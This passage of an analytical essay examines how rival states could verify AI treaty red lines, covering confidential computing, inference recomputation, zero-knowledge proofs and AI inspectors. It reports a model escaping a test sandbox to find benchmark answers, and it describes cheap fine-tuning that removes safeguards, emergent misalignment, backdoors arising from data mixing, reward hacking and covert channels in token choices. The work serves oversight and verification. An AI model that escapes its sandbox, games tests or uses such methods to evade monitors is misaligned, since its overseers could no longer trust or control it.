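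Anyone can repeat a test on public weights, which is a better safeguard than good intentions. China could run the same benchmark on the same file and publish its own score. Small differences between scores would still matter if a treaty set a sharp threshold. CAISI's report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on the browser test, and the joint assessment gives it 24 percent. If the limit were 23 percent, the model would be under it in one report and over it in the other.

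### What public weights can show

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good example of how far unaided checking can go. When Moonshot announced the model in October 2026, it said it had removed hacking material from the training. The company filtered the text the model learned from and the practice tasks it trained on later, but kept general coding, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It didn't want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

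*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filtered model solved 81 percent of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the filtering solved 90.5 percent. The filtered model failed twice as often, but it still solved far more tasks than K3, which solved 33.3 percent. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model scored 85.7 percent. On its own figures, Moonshot therefore kept its promise about the frontier, but it released a model much better at hacking than its last one.

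Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check these numbers when the company announced the model. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4. A rival with the weights can test the model's hacking skill on tasks of its own choosing. It can also fine-tune the model on hacking material and see how quickly the missing ability returns, which would be more informative for a capability line than the score at release.

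A rival can't confirm how much filtering weakened Moonshot's model by testing the public weights. It would need the training data or the unfiltered version, which Moonshot used for comparison but didn't release. A rival government should worry more about the unfiltered version, because it solved more tasks and testing the public weights doesn't reveal who can use it. Any developer that weakens a model before publishing it leaves rivals unable to test the stronger version, even if its motives are good.

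Public testing can reveal how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Constantin reports that in August 2026, K3 got out of a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online. The incident drew scrutiny even though no inspection agreement was in place.

### Which safety work can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues are more hopeful about cooperation than Vaynman and Volpe. They considered four risks in each of four kinds of joint work on AI safety. Cooperation might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm.

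Bucknall and colleagues judged research on verification methods, and protocols such as incident-reporting standards, to be easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. A verification method confirms something a developer already claims, such as how much computing power it used in a training run, so it need not teach anyone how to build a better model. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. A partner could still hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool and later use the backdoor to fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

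The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

Bucknall and colleagues were judging joint research, not inspections, so the two views can both be right. American and Chinese scientists could design a test together, and each government could still refuse to let the other run it on its best model. Bucknall and colleagues are themselves cautious about joint testing, because partners may need privileged access to the models and the testing systems.

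The risk depends on the model and the red line, so not all access seems too risky. Testing an open-weight model exposes nothing new. For a closed model already on sale, a supervised test with safeguards on adds little to what a rival could learn as an ordinary customer. Tests for replication or power seeking can use routine office and server tasks, so the questions need not contain state secrets. Cyber and weapons tests are much more sensitive for both sides. Legal barriers may also grow. AsiaOne reports that China proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws, so a joint cyber test might need an exemption.

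A first agreement could cover replication and power seeking in models that are already public. This would give the two governments practice and some evidence about each other's methods. It would leave out bare and unreleased models, which worry them most. For those models, the objection that testing reveals too much is persuasive as long as a test requires handing over the weights or letting the rival watch the model run.

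An outside body could in principle test such models and report only whether they comply. Both states would have to believe that it was impartial and that the other side had not infiltrated it. They have reason to doubt this, because the CIA used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy. Britain's AI Security Institute has the skill, but China would probably not regard it as neutral because it has done joint assessments with CAISI, its American counterpart.

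Political conditions can also change how much risk governments will accept. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that during periods of uncertainty, such as a change of leadership, states that expect deception have sometimes taken a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. A government that took such a risk with AI would still want to limit what information the testers could take away.

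## Can a model be tested without exposing its secrets?

A developer could keep its weights secret, and a tester its questions, if both were loaded into a sealed computer that released only a short answer. Scher and Thiergart consider this problem nearly solved in theory, at least for simple tests. In practice, two rival governments would have to trust the same computer.

### One test, step by step

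Suppose a government wants to know whether a rival's unreleased model can take over a certain simulated network. The developer first runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash. The developer gives the hash to the government. It can't secretly substitute a less dangerous model later, because the hashes wouldn't match.

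Both sides then read and approve the program that will run the test. Baker and colleagues suggest this program could let the tester put questions to the model but not read individual weights.

The test uses confidential computing, in which sealed hardware hides the data from whoever operates it. The developer encrypts the weights, the tester encrypts the questions, and the hardware decrypts both only for the approved program. When the program finishes, the chip uses its secret key to sign the result together with hashes of the weights and the code. The tester checks the signature and compares the hash of the weights with the one the developer handed over.

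A test's result can be a single "pass" or "fail", which is one bit of information. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights contains about 1.1 trillion bits, so even a million such results could reveal less than a millionth of the weights' content.

| Step | What the developer must trust | What the tester must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The hash gives away nothing about the weights | The developer fingerprinted the model it really uses |
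| Approved code | The code has no hidden way to copy the weights out | The developer can't train the model to pass just this test |
| Sealed run | The tester's government can't get into the hardware | The developer, who may own the hardware, can't read the questions or fake the run |
| Answer | Nothing else leaves, for instance through the timing of the answer | Nobody has extracted the chip's signing key |

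If the computer releases only a "fail," though, nobody can check whether it is a false alarm. Cankaya writes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, that the agreement will soon collapse if the tester treats every technical mismatch as cheating, but that the test loses its deterrent effect if the developer can blame malfunctions. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what the computer releases after a fail, perhaps the one transcript in question.

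Good tests also involve more than a fixed list of questions. Testers may want to fine-tune the model or read its internal activity, and Scher and Thiergart expect writing pre-approved code for all this to be complicated.

### Is the tested model the one in service?

The hash identifies the file that the tester examined, but it doesn't show that the developer later uses the same file to answer requests. If the developer ran its whole service in sealed hardware, the chips could also sign the hash of the file in use. Otherwise, the tester can pick samples of the service's output and recompute them with the hashed weights, again in a protected place.

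This works because the randomness in a model's answers is repeatable. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score. The software commonly adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A generator produces these random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the developer records the prompt, the seed and the output, anyone with the weights can check whether the model produces that output.

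Repeated runs of the same model on the same input still differ slightly, because chips round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. If a chip kept only three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 would round to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 would still leave 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.008, and the total would then round to 1.01. The order depends on how many requests the server handles at once. When two tokens are almost tied, a different order can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, with randomness switched off, answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs.

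So an honest developer will sometimes fail an exact comparison, and a dishonest one can blame a mismatch on rounding. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's description of a service that checks answers by rerunning them, says that a single bit of drift is enough to make the two hard to tell apart.

Karvonen and colleagues found a way to tolerate the noise. The checker feeds the developer's finished text through a trusted copy of the model and works out, at each position, which token that copy would have chosen given the same preceding text and seed. Because the checker uses the developer's text instead of generating a new answer, one early difference doesn't throw off the later comparisons. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. For the others, the checker measures how far the developer's token fell behind its own choice. If its own choice has a total of 12.31 and the developer's token has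 12.30, rounding is a good explanation, but if the developer's token has 7.50, a different model or setting probably produced it. The checker sets the threshold for a suspicious gap by measuring honest machines first.

With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a compressed copy that stored each weight in 4 bits. An entirely different model should be easier to detect. Small changes were harder to catch when the researchers accepted two types of Nvidia chip as legitimate, because this widened the range of acceptable variation.

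A check that needs less computation compares compressed records of the model's internal activity, and it detected the 4-bit copy from two tokens. But it shows only that the fingerprinted weights could have processed the text, not that they generated it. A developer could generate an answer with a forbidden model, run the text through the permitted one and submit the resulting record.

Ordinary software differences can also look like cheating. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a popular program that sometimes skips the random draw when only one candidate token is left. If the checker's program draws anyway, the two random number generators fall out of step, and later tokens may differ even though both sides are honest.

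Even a good match leaves room for hidden messages. If 2 percent of tokens could legitimately take either of two values, a million tokens contain about 20,000 such choices. At one bit each, these could carry about a page of text, enough to leak a password but far too little to leak the weights.

Developers could remove the variation by forcing chips to add in a fixed order, but *LLM-42* (2026) points out that this gives up much of the parallel work that makes the chips fast. Cankaya would instead have the developer record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests they processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment. A checker could then reproduce the rounding exactly, even on other hardware, and Cankaya has done so for a model with four billion weights. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *A system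 overview for near term low trust AI compute*, objected that requiring repeatable results for all work in a data center would slow nearly everything down and drive serious projects to unmonitored chips. Someone replied that identical results are normal when conditions stay fixed.

The number of samples doesn't have to grow with the size of the service. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 samples without a mismatch cap the share of false records at about 0.1 percent. The tester must choose the samples after the developer has committed to its records. In Cankaya's design, network taps copy the traffic passing through cables and hash everything that enters or leaves a group of servers. The tester keeps the hashes, and the developer keeps the data until the tester asks for a sample.

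### Could a state break the seal?

Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing for AI chips. AISI has used some of the available hardware to run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Those partners had little reason to attack each other's equipment, but a rival state would have good reason to, and the chips might be in its own buildings.

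In 2024, Scher and Thiergart reported that confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 worked only with a single chip, while large models need several. Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks, and the chips had not had enough real-world testing to justify confidence in them. Baker and colleagues add that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security component that had a high certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Models like the two that took over Zero Energy would presumably help an attacker find more.

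The supply chain is another difficulty, because either Washington would have to trust Huawei's chips or Beijing would have to trust Nvidia's. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Scher and Thiergart accept the objection and think secure hardware could be years away. They reply that inspectors could be given access instead, either by watching the developer's own staff run the tests or by working inside a data center that both sides trust. This needs no new chips, but it exposes more of the developer's secrets.

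Baker and colleagues propose moving the checking off the AI chips. A fast chip is hard to secure because every precaution slows the chip or delays its release. A separate monitoring device can be slow and simple, and both sides can agree on its design and take apart randomly chosen units.

Cankaya adds that a state trying to cheat secretly must defeat every layer of protection on every attempt, since one visible failure gives it away. This makes detection more likely even if no single layer is perfect. However, the state can build a replica and rehearse until its attack works reliably.

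### A room that both sides guard

Baker and colleagues propose small clusters of computers that can receive a lot of information but send out very little. The developer's side would control the outer room, block radio signals with a metal enclosure and check what people take out. The tester would focus on making sure the computers run the agreed test.

Cankaya's version uses three small clusters instead of a shared chip. They sit inside the developer's data center, cut off from other networks. The developer's side trusts one, the tester's side another and a third party the last, and each comes from a different supply chain. All three receive the same inputs, and an answer leaves only if they agree. Simple glass-fiber splitters let both sides see exactly what goes out. A machine rigged to malfunction could still leak one bit per fault, so the two states would need to limit the number of faults.

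The whole arrangement might fit in three server racks. Cankaya's target is for verification to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, but nobody has built the full system. According to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, about 40 researchers at a workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a similar plan. They also found almost no researchers in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties, which is a serious gap if China has to help design the equipment.

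### Lessons from warhead inspections

Nuclear scientists faced a similar problem when they wanted inspectors to confirm that a warhead was real without learning its design. They developed information barriers, which measure a warhead's radiation and show the inspector only a yes or a no. One system, CIVET, ran jointly developed software on simple computers that both sides could inspect. Another, TRIS, used custom electronics for one narrow comparison. Cankaya notes that three decades of such work have produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips.

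In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid the electronics. Inspectors would send a beam of neutrons through the warhead onto detectors that the warhead's owner had preloaded with a secret count, the complement of what a genuine warhead lets through. If a genuine warhead lets 700 neutrons through to some spot, the owner preloads 300, and the inspectors see 1,000 there and everywhere else. A fake that lets through 650 produces 950. The owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which one to use on a trusted reference warhead and which to use on the warhead being tested. An owner who has loaded one set to disguise a fake has an even chance of exposure.

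This method shows whether two objects are the same. For AI models, a hash does that far more easily, because computers can copy a file exactly. The analogy fails when a tester needs to know what a model does, because the tester then has to run it on fast, complicated chips. Nuclear scientists never managed to make electronics of that kind trustworthy to both sides. Nuclear and AI sites also differ. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) points out that computing power has many more civilian uses than fissile material does.

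### Proofs without a sealed room

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement is true without revealing why. A developer could prove that the fingerprinted weights produced a given answer to a given prompt. The tester could check the proof on its own computers, so neither side would need to trust a chip or a guard.

Producing the proof is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. They also cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, which assumes a separate pass for every token. Cankaya writes that the same system took 803 seconds on one Nvidia chip to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens, so a proof about a finished text could take about 13 minutes. At that speed, 3,000 checks would take 28 days on one chip, or less than seven hours on 100. Proving time appears to grow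 with roughly the square root of model size. If that trend held, the same checks on a model 100 times larger would take about three days on 100 chips.

Zero-knowledge proofs also have limits that more chips would not remove. The proofs use whole numbers, so they verify a close approximation of what the AI chips calculated. Researchers have not yet reproduced the chips' rounding inside a proof. Standard versions also reveal the model's architecture (the number and arrangement of its layers). The developer also sees the prompts, because it runs the model. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore better suited to checking which model is in use than to testing a model with secret questions.

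### An AI as inspector

An AI system could read confidential material, such as a suspicious transcript, in the sealed room and report only its conclusion, so a foreign inspector would not have to see the material. Cankaya describes a research system called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals at most two bits. Another prototype, built on Anthropic's Claude, used readings such as power use to judge whether chips were training a model or running one.

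Both governments would have to trust the AI inspector, and Beijing is unlikely to accept Claude in that role. They could choose an open-weight model and examine it together, but they might miss a hidden backdoor. The developer could also plant instructions in its files telling the inspector to report "true". An AI inspector would also need a secure place to run, so it would supplement the other methods, not replace them.

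| Method | What both sides must trust | Maturity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | The chip, its maker and its seal | AISI pilot between friendly partners | Perhaps $120 billion if four million chips needed replacing |
| Jointly guarded cluster | The guards, the cabling and, for each side, its own machines | Designs and early pilots | Target of under 10 percent of the monitored hardware |
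| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that checks it | Works on models with 13 billion weights | 803 seconds per pass on one chip |
| AI inspector | The inspecting model and the computer it runs on | Research prototypes | No reliable estimate |

### The 2026 pilots

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is one of two companies building parts of these systems on real hardware. Its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with the recomputation method of Karvonen and colleagues on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is also working on ways to confirm that a computer's memory is empty, so that nobody can hide a second model there.

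The other project adds a team that will try to defeat the verification equipment. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month plan for two servers, with 16 H100s in total, at a government-funded research institute that uses them for ordinary work. The equipment is meant to confirm where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded. The institute's team will attack it by, for instance, faking power readings, forging the chips' signed statements or physically tampering with the servers. Lucid doesn't see the team's test plan in advance and has promised to publish the results even if the equipment fails.

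Neither company's account includes results yet, so there are no measured failures to learn from. Lucid's summary of a progress review by Amodo is discouraging. The algorithms have advanced a good deal, but the review rates recomputation server security, network tap installation and physical security as "not on track". Attempts to break a recomputation system had not started. Lucid also acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and describes its project as "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

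## Does a test result still hold after the model changes?

A test result for an AI model applies to one file of weights, running with particular instructions and tools and a set amount of computing time per task. The owner can change any of these the next day, and the model may then do things it didn't do in the test. By contrast, a missile that inspectors identified at the gate of the Votkinsk plant was still the same missile a year later.

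A developer that uses five versions of a model, four sets of standing instructions, six sets of tools and three settings for computing time has 360 configurations. Inspectors would need almost a year to test each one for a single day, so they have to guess which changes matter, knowing that some very small ones do.

### Further training

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards cheaply. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), researchers used OpenAI's own customization service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples designed to remove its safeguards. This cost less than $0.20, and the model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. According to *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), a paper mainly about image generators, the same researchers worried most about customers who accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by training it on harmless material. Later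 work found that fine-tuning weakened GPT-4's safeguards too.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete. A company can screen the training data that its customers submit, but a government that trains a model on its own computers faces no such screening. Red lines based on capabilities are less exposed to this problem, provided that inspectors tested the bare model.

Training a model on a narrow subject can also change how it behaves on others. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to name birds using outdated names from an 1838 book. The model took on a broad nineteenth-century persona. In one of their own experiments, Clarke and colleagues trained a small model on risky financial advice, and it became misaligned, acting against people's interests on prompts of every kind. Researchers call this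 spread from a narrow fault to a general one emergent misalignment. An inspector who read that an update concerned financial advice would have little reason to repeat the test for power seeking, though the update could have changed its result.

*Homeopathic Learning* shows that mixing good examples into the training data, a suggested precaution, can sometimes make matters worse. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion weights, to always answer in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, a copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time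 when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

The mixture had created a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular cue. Clarke and colleagues think that a model trained only on Michael's lists links the German habit to continuing lists, a task that doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. When the training data also includes other users' lists, the model learns that the task alone doesn't bring out the habit, so it links the habit to Michael's name.

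The effect also appears with harmful behavior. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the grading of a task instead of doing it properly. Each example included an instruction asking for this behavior, which developers do to stop the habit from spreading to other situations. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time when it saw that instruction, compared with 4.3 percent before this training. When clean examples made up four-fifths of the data, the rate rose to 15.7 percent. With an ordinary instruction, it stayed at 4.5 percent.

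Inspectors who reviewed the two datasets separately would have approved both. Nothing in the number lists looked wrong. The outcome also depended on the training procedure, since the model never developed the German habit when the researchers switched to a simpler algorithm for adjusting the weights. To predict what an update will do, inspectors would need to know all the data in it and how the developer trained on them.

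The experiments mostly used small models and deliberately constructed data, so the result may not hold for the largest systems. But a backdoor of this kind could arise without bad intentions. Some developers train a new model on the outputs of several specialized models. Clarke and colleagues suggest that if one specialized model has a fault, the new model could show that fault only in the specialized model's field, and a test that left out that field would miss it.

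Repairs can mislead inspectors in a similar way. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and others on standard fixes for emergent misalignment, such as further training on harmless data. After these fixes, the models behaved well on ordinary prompts but misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the faulty training data. If a developer retrains a model that failed a test, inspectors should therefore include prompts resembling that data in the retest.

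Ordinary training can also activate behavior that someone planted earlier. In *All-in-One* (2026), further training on one public dataset switched on a hidden behavior in an 8-billion-weight model, while training on another dataset had little effect. A state accused of a breach could truthfully say that its latest update contained nothing suspicious.

### The same weights with better tools

A model can also gain abilities while its weights stay the same. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple visual games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on it with an adapted setup and 70.3 percent with the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 percent, respectively.

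In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detailed results for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize tested at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computing time the model uses for thinking.

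| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

One model thus scored anywhere from 17.5 to 99.9 percent. In the standard setup, more reasoning usually helped, but the model did better with none than with a little. In the adapted setup, it scored best at the third-highest reasoning level. Inspectors therefore can't treat the result at the highest setting as an upper limit. A lower setting wouldn't necessarily save money either, since the standard run with no reasoning cost about $50,000, while the best adapted run cost about $19,000.

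The setup can even change which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2 percent. In ARC Prize's overall list, which includes adapted runs, GPT-6.2 leads with 100 percent, and Fable has 97.7 percent. If rival states agreed to compare their models on a single setup, each would presumably argue for the setup that made its own models look less dangerous.

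OpenAI and ARC Prize have already had a milder version of this argument. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that scores tripled when the company kept the reasoning and condensed old material. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, while ARC Prize wants a uniform method so that comparisons are fair. Both positions are reasonable, but OpenAI's is more relevant to a capability line because a rival will use the best tools it has.

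Scaffolding that helps a model on one task may not help it on another, so inspectors can't measure the gain on one task and assume the same gain elsewhere. In tests with Duke University, which The Decoder also describes, researchers built scaffolding by hand for one of the games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game with its help and zero on an unfamiliar one.

Models now also build some of their own scaffolding. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code in a sandbox, the model wrote new tools for each game, including route finders, planners and programs that checked its predictions against what happened. For one maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a pathfinding program, then added others for combat and for the patrols. A model that can run code may therefore add tools after a test even if its developer promises not to.

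### What a fingerprint can't tell

A hash identifies a file exactly, but it doesn't reliably show whether the file's owner has changed what the model can do. ARC Prize lists two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, from September and October 2026, and the score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 3.26 to 5.81 percent between them. If their weights differ, so do their hashes, even though the score rose by less than three points. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort gained 36 points from the adapted setup, which would not have changed its hash.

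Measuring how much a model's weights have changed might not help much in judging whether an earlier test result still holds. Training on ten examples presumably changes the weights very little, yet it was enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. If the hash of the weights changes, inspectors have reason to ask the developer what happened, but if they treated every change as a breach, they would accuse developers that had just repaired a flaw.

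### A two-week update and a six-week test

Suppose a developer updates a model every two weeks and a full test takes six weeks. Inspectors start with the version that enters service in week 0. By the time they finish, in week 6, the developer has replaced the model three times. They then test the version that enters service that week, finish in week 12, and so on. Each result concerns a version that went out of service four weeks earlier, and the inspectors test only one version in three.

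If an update introduces a forbidden ability that later versions keep, even a test that never misses will find it late. A single team will find it after six weeks if it first appears in a version they test, and after eight or ten weeks if it first appears in one of the two versions they skip, for an average of eight weeks. Three teams working in parallel could test every version, but this would only cut the average to six weeks. If the ability is present in only one version, a single team has a one in three chance of testing that version. With the 70 percent test from the earlier detection example, the team's chance of catching the breach falls to about 23 percent.

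The developer could instead hold every version back until it passes. With three teams, it could still release an update every two weeks, each six weeks old. This is probably the best arrangement for a public service, though customers would also wait six weeks for urgent repairs. It is less useful for internal deployment, because the developer would have the new version on its own computers during the wait, and the Beijing red lines apply to systems as soon as they are developed.

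An update every two weeks is a little faster than most published release schedules. ARC Prize lists seven Anthropic models dated between June 9 and November 9, 2026, or one every three and a half weeks on average. New versions of Fable, the company's top public model, came ten to twelve weeks apart. One team running six-week tests could keep up with Fable alone, but not with all of Anthropic's models.

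### Five ways to keep a result current

| Remedy | What it handles well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retest after set triggers | Large, visible changes | Small changes that slip under the trigger |
| Test the worst modified version | Later fine-tuning and better tools | Unsuitable for propensity lines |
| Safety margin | Gradual improvement after the test | Flags harmless models |
| Locked configuration | Changes to a hosted service | Delays repairs and doesn't cover other copies |
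| Continuous monitoring | What the model does in real use | Dormant abilities, and copies elsewhere |

In the two-week example, a single team can finish eight full tests a year while the developer produces 26 versions, so at least two-thirds of versions would have to be cleared on quicker evidence. A treaty might require a full test after a certain amount of further training, after new tools or longer running times, after a jump in the score on a short test, or after a serious incident. Each of these triggers would miss some changes. Further training on ten examples would fall below any sensible threshold for the amount of training, and a backdoor might not affect the score on a short test.

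Triggers also have to be based on the total change since the last full test. Suppose a five-point rise in the score triggers a new full test and each update adds two points. If inspectors compare each version with the previous one, 26 updates in a year could raise the score by 52 points without triggering a test. If they compare each version with the last one they fully tested, the third update triggers a new test.

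Results should also expire even if the model hasn't changed, because tools improve. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6's score of 7.8 percent with a date of July 9, 2026, and OpenAI published its tripled scores on July 29. A certificate based on the official setup would have been badly out of date in less than three weeks.

Inspectors could try to anticipate such changes by testing modified versions of the model. They would remove its refusals, fine-tune it on the dangerous task, attach the best tools they have and vary the computing time, then judge it by its highest score. The result should hold for longer, since less untapped ability would remain for the owner's later changes to bring out. The inspectors would need the weights or a sealed computer that lets them train the model, which makes the test harder to run without exposing secrets. They could also overlook a tool that the rival's engineers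 later find.

Training a model to see whether it can be made to cross a red line makes little sense when the line concerns what the model tends to do. Someone who tries to train a capable model to deceive people or gather power can probably succeed, so every capable model would fail the test. For these lines, inspectors have to test the version in use and repeat the test when the model changes.

A safety margin allows for improvements that inspectors can't foresee. If a score of 75 percent is dangerous and inspectors expect better tools to triple a score at most, they would investigate any model that scores above 25 percent. On ARC-AGI-3, a factor of three would have been enough for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose score rose by a factor of 1.4, and for Gemini 4 Argon, whose score doubled. It would not have been enough for GPT-6 Astra tested at low effort, where the adapted setup raised the score from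 17.5 to 98 percent. The margin therefore has to be larger when testers have tried less hard. With a large margin, however, inspectors also investigate more models that never become dangerous, and these false alarms make compliance less attractive.

Locking the tested configuration reduces the need to guess whether a result still holds. The developer would commit to specific weights, instructions, tools and time limits, and sealed hardware could sign a record of all of them. Because GPT-6 Astra made tools, a lock would also have to restrict what code a model may write and run, which customers who use it for programming would dislike. The lock could allow urgent repairs to run for a few weeks before a retest, but a developer could use that exception to introduce a forbidden change.

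Scher and Thiergart call monitoring every running copy of a model critical to many policy goals, but difficult because inspectors must know about all the copies. They propose combining strong security, to keep the weights from leaving a data center, with close monitoring of the center. Inspectors would then see the real configuration doing real work, including the rare tasks and cues that a test leaves out. This approach best suits red lines on propensity and use, because a model that has a forbidden ability but never uses it would leave no evidence of that ability in the logs.

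They also suggest building AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research but may be extremely difficult for future ones. A more immediate problem for rival states is that a government that can fine-tune its own model can probably train such a principle out of it. The principle would therefore be useful only if the weights were also locked.

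The remedies work better together. For a hosted model, inspectors could test the worst modified version against the capability lines once or twice a year, with a margin. For the lines on behavior, they could use triggers and monitoring. The states would still rely on the developer to report its changes or on hardware that both sides trust.

### Released weights

As the London signatories warned, a developer can't recall published weights, because anyone who has downloaded the file can store it offline and run it without contacting the developer. Publishing a corrected version doesn't change the old one on other people's computers. Searching for the file by its hash would miss any copy in which someone had altered even a single weight.

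Locks and monitoring don't work once a model's weights are published, because the developer no longer controls the instructions, the tools or the further training. *Safety Alignment Backfires* notes that it is hard to hold people who have the weights to particular fine-tuning methods or data. A rival can keep testing the published file with newer tools. But if the model fails, the developer can't take it offline that day, as it could with a hosted model, so governments only learn from the retest what they now have to defend against.

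For open-weight models, the worst-case test has to come before release, and the margin has to cover whatever people learn to do with the model for as long as it remains useful. Nobody knows how large that margin should be. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled after changes to two settings, and anyone could look for similar changes to an open-weight model.

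## How would anyone find models that are never declared?

Retesting a model, locking its configuration and monitoring its use all require inspectors to know the model exists. In the earlier detection example, a cheating state did best by never declaring its model.

A model can stay undeclared in several ways. A company may train it in a well-known data center and let only its own staff use it, so inspectors know about the data center but not the model. An army or intelligence agency may run it on computers in secret locations. A state may also hide a data center and train the model there.

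### Inside the company

Outsiders can miss much of what happens inside AI companies, partly because a company can keep a model internal without breaking any rule. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that companies will first use their most advanced systems internally, and that this stage appears to be ungoverned. It warns that a misaligned system could influence the development of its successors, and that a company could gain a great deal of power before outsiders noticed. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported gaps in one company's monitoring of its internal agents, so even a developer may not fully know what its own models do.

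On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and withholds the methods. The companies told the American government before making the announcement. They see no immediate threat to the public, but both now plan to switch to newer encryption standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

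Finding such a weakness is not an attack, so the announcement doesn't prove that either model crosses the Beijing line on cyberattacks. But it shows how late a rival might learn of a major new ability. Before the announcement, a Chinese official without secret sources would have had only hints. One came three days earlier, when, according to The Record, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same move. If the companies and Washington had kept quiet, the official might have learned nothing.

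Baker and colleagues point out that checking public products would miss propaganda operations, hacking campaigns and AI research that a developer runs in private. A dishonest developer might also recognize a tester by its questions or internet address and give it false results.

Negotiators could instead require developers to declare a model before release. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describe what inspectors could check at each stage. Before training, inspectors could examine the planned data, algorithms and settings, and the chips could stay locked until the plan passed. However, a plan doesn't reliably show what the model will be able to do. During training, inspectors could run quick automatic tests on unfinished versions. After training, they could test the finished model thoroughly, but by then a forbidden model would already exist.

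### Armies and intelligence agencies

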